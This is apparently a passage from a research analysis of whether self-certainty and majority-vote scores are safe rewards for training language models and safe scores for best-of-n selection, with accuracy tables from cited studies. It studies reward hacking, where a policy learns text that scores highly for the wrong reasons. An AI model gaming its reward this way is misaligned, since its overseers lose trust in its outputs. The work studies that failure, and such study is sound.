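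Training stayed stable when the current policy scored its own responses, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that this self-scoring prevents reward hacking. They also report that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect MATH-500 responses better after this training than after training on correct answers. But this comparison combines responses to different questions, so it has the same weakness as the plots discussed earlier.

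### A decline after twenty updates

Later results contradict the claim that an updated scorer prevents the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, also trained models on MATH with self-certainty from the current policy. Their setup was very similar, with 128 problems per update, eight responses to each and the same KL penalty of 0.005. Accuracy on MATH-500 changed as follows:

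| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Four of the five models ended below their starting accuracy. Two of them improved at first, while the other two were already slightly worse at update 20. Only the math-specialized model kept improving. On GSM8K, the declines were smaller, and two of the four models were still above their starting accuracy after 80 updates.

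Both papers use Qwen2.5-3B, so differences between models can't explain why Zhao and colleagues saw stable training. The cause may be other training settings or when each run stopped. If it is when the runs stopped, the score is too sensitive to training length to be safe.

The early gain for Qwen2.5-3B came almost entirely from formatting. Zhang and colleagues checked its MATH-500 responses for correct answers, whether or not they were in the required format:

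| Updates | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The model had about as many correct answers at update 20 as at the start, but nearly all of them were now in a format that the test could read. By update 40, it had lost about 30. (The paper gives 235 correct answers at that point, but this appears to be the number of wrong ones. The separate counts add up to 261, which also matches the measured accuracy.)

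Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to a shift from too little confidence to too much. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on self-certainty lowers entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are. As entropy fell, words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency dropped from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates.

One algebra problem shows both extremes in a training run of Qwen3-1.7B that used low entropy directly as the reward. Before training, the model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, then kept checking until it reached the length limit. At update 40, it gave the correct answer and stopped. At update 80, it made an algebra mistake and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

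Improvement also depended on the starting entropy. Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained the mixtures on self-certainty. Mixtures that started with an entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or below hardly improved. This supports their view that the reward mainly helps a model that begins with too little confidence.

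### What training can show about selection

Training changes the policy and its confidence, while selection changes neither, so a collapse in training may be weak evidence about a curve of accuracy against n. This objection is strong for the collapse under majority vote, because on a fixed policy, 0 can't win a vote about grams of sucrose unless it is already the most common answer, and drawing more samples doesn't change which answer the policy gives most often.

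The objection is weaker when the scorer stays fixed during training. The score then works as it does in selection, and only the policy changes. The results differ between the two methods:

| Reward | Computed from the fixed starting model | Computed from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | stable | rises, then collapses on a hard dataset |
| Self-certainty | collapses near update 100 | stable for Zhao and colleagues, falls in four of five models for Zhang and colleagues |

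A fixed vote label leaves little to exploit because only one answer earns the reward. A fixed self-certainty scorer can score any text, so the policy can learn to produce text that scores highly for the wrong reasons. This matches the KL comparison, in which the KL divergence from voting levels off at −ln p as the number of samples grows, while the divergence from selection by self-certainty has no such limit.

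The collapse with a fixed scorer is therefore evidence that self-certainty is not a safe score. Optimization can find bad responses with very high self-certainty, but best-of-n finds them only if the starting policy sometimes writes them. If one response in 10,000 had a solved problem added at the end, 64 samples would include such a response only 0.6% of the time, and 10,000 samples would 63% of the time. If the rate were one in a trillion, no practical number of samples would be likely to include one.

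Training can move a policy much further than sampling can. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion samples to move a policy by 20 nats of KL divergence. The same number of nats also doesn't have the same effect under both methods, since reinforcement learning needed far more nats than best-of-n for a similar effect in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

An older example comes from machine translation, where the policy and its scores stay fixed. When researchers searched more widely for the model's most probable translation, quality eventually fell, often because the most probable translations were too short.

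Weak selection therefore remains a plausible explanation for the rising self-certainty curves up to n = 64. A direct test would measure how often the starting policy writes the kinds of responses that training exploited, and whether they score higher or lower than its best correct responses, and by how much. This would show roughly how many samples are needed before such responses start being selected, without drawing that many for every question.

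For MBR, the argument that the score is safe depends on the utility metric. Selecting with a trained metric overfits that metric with as few as 20 candidates, so selection can exploit flaws in the score even when no policy is trained against it. It is unknown whether those flaws eventually outweigh the gains.
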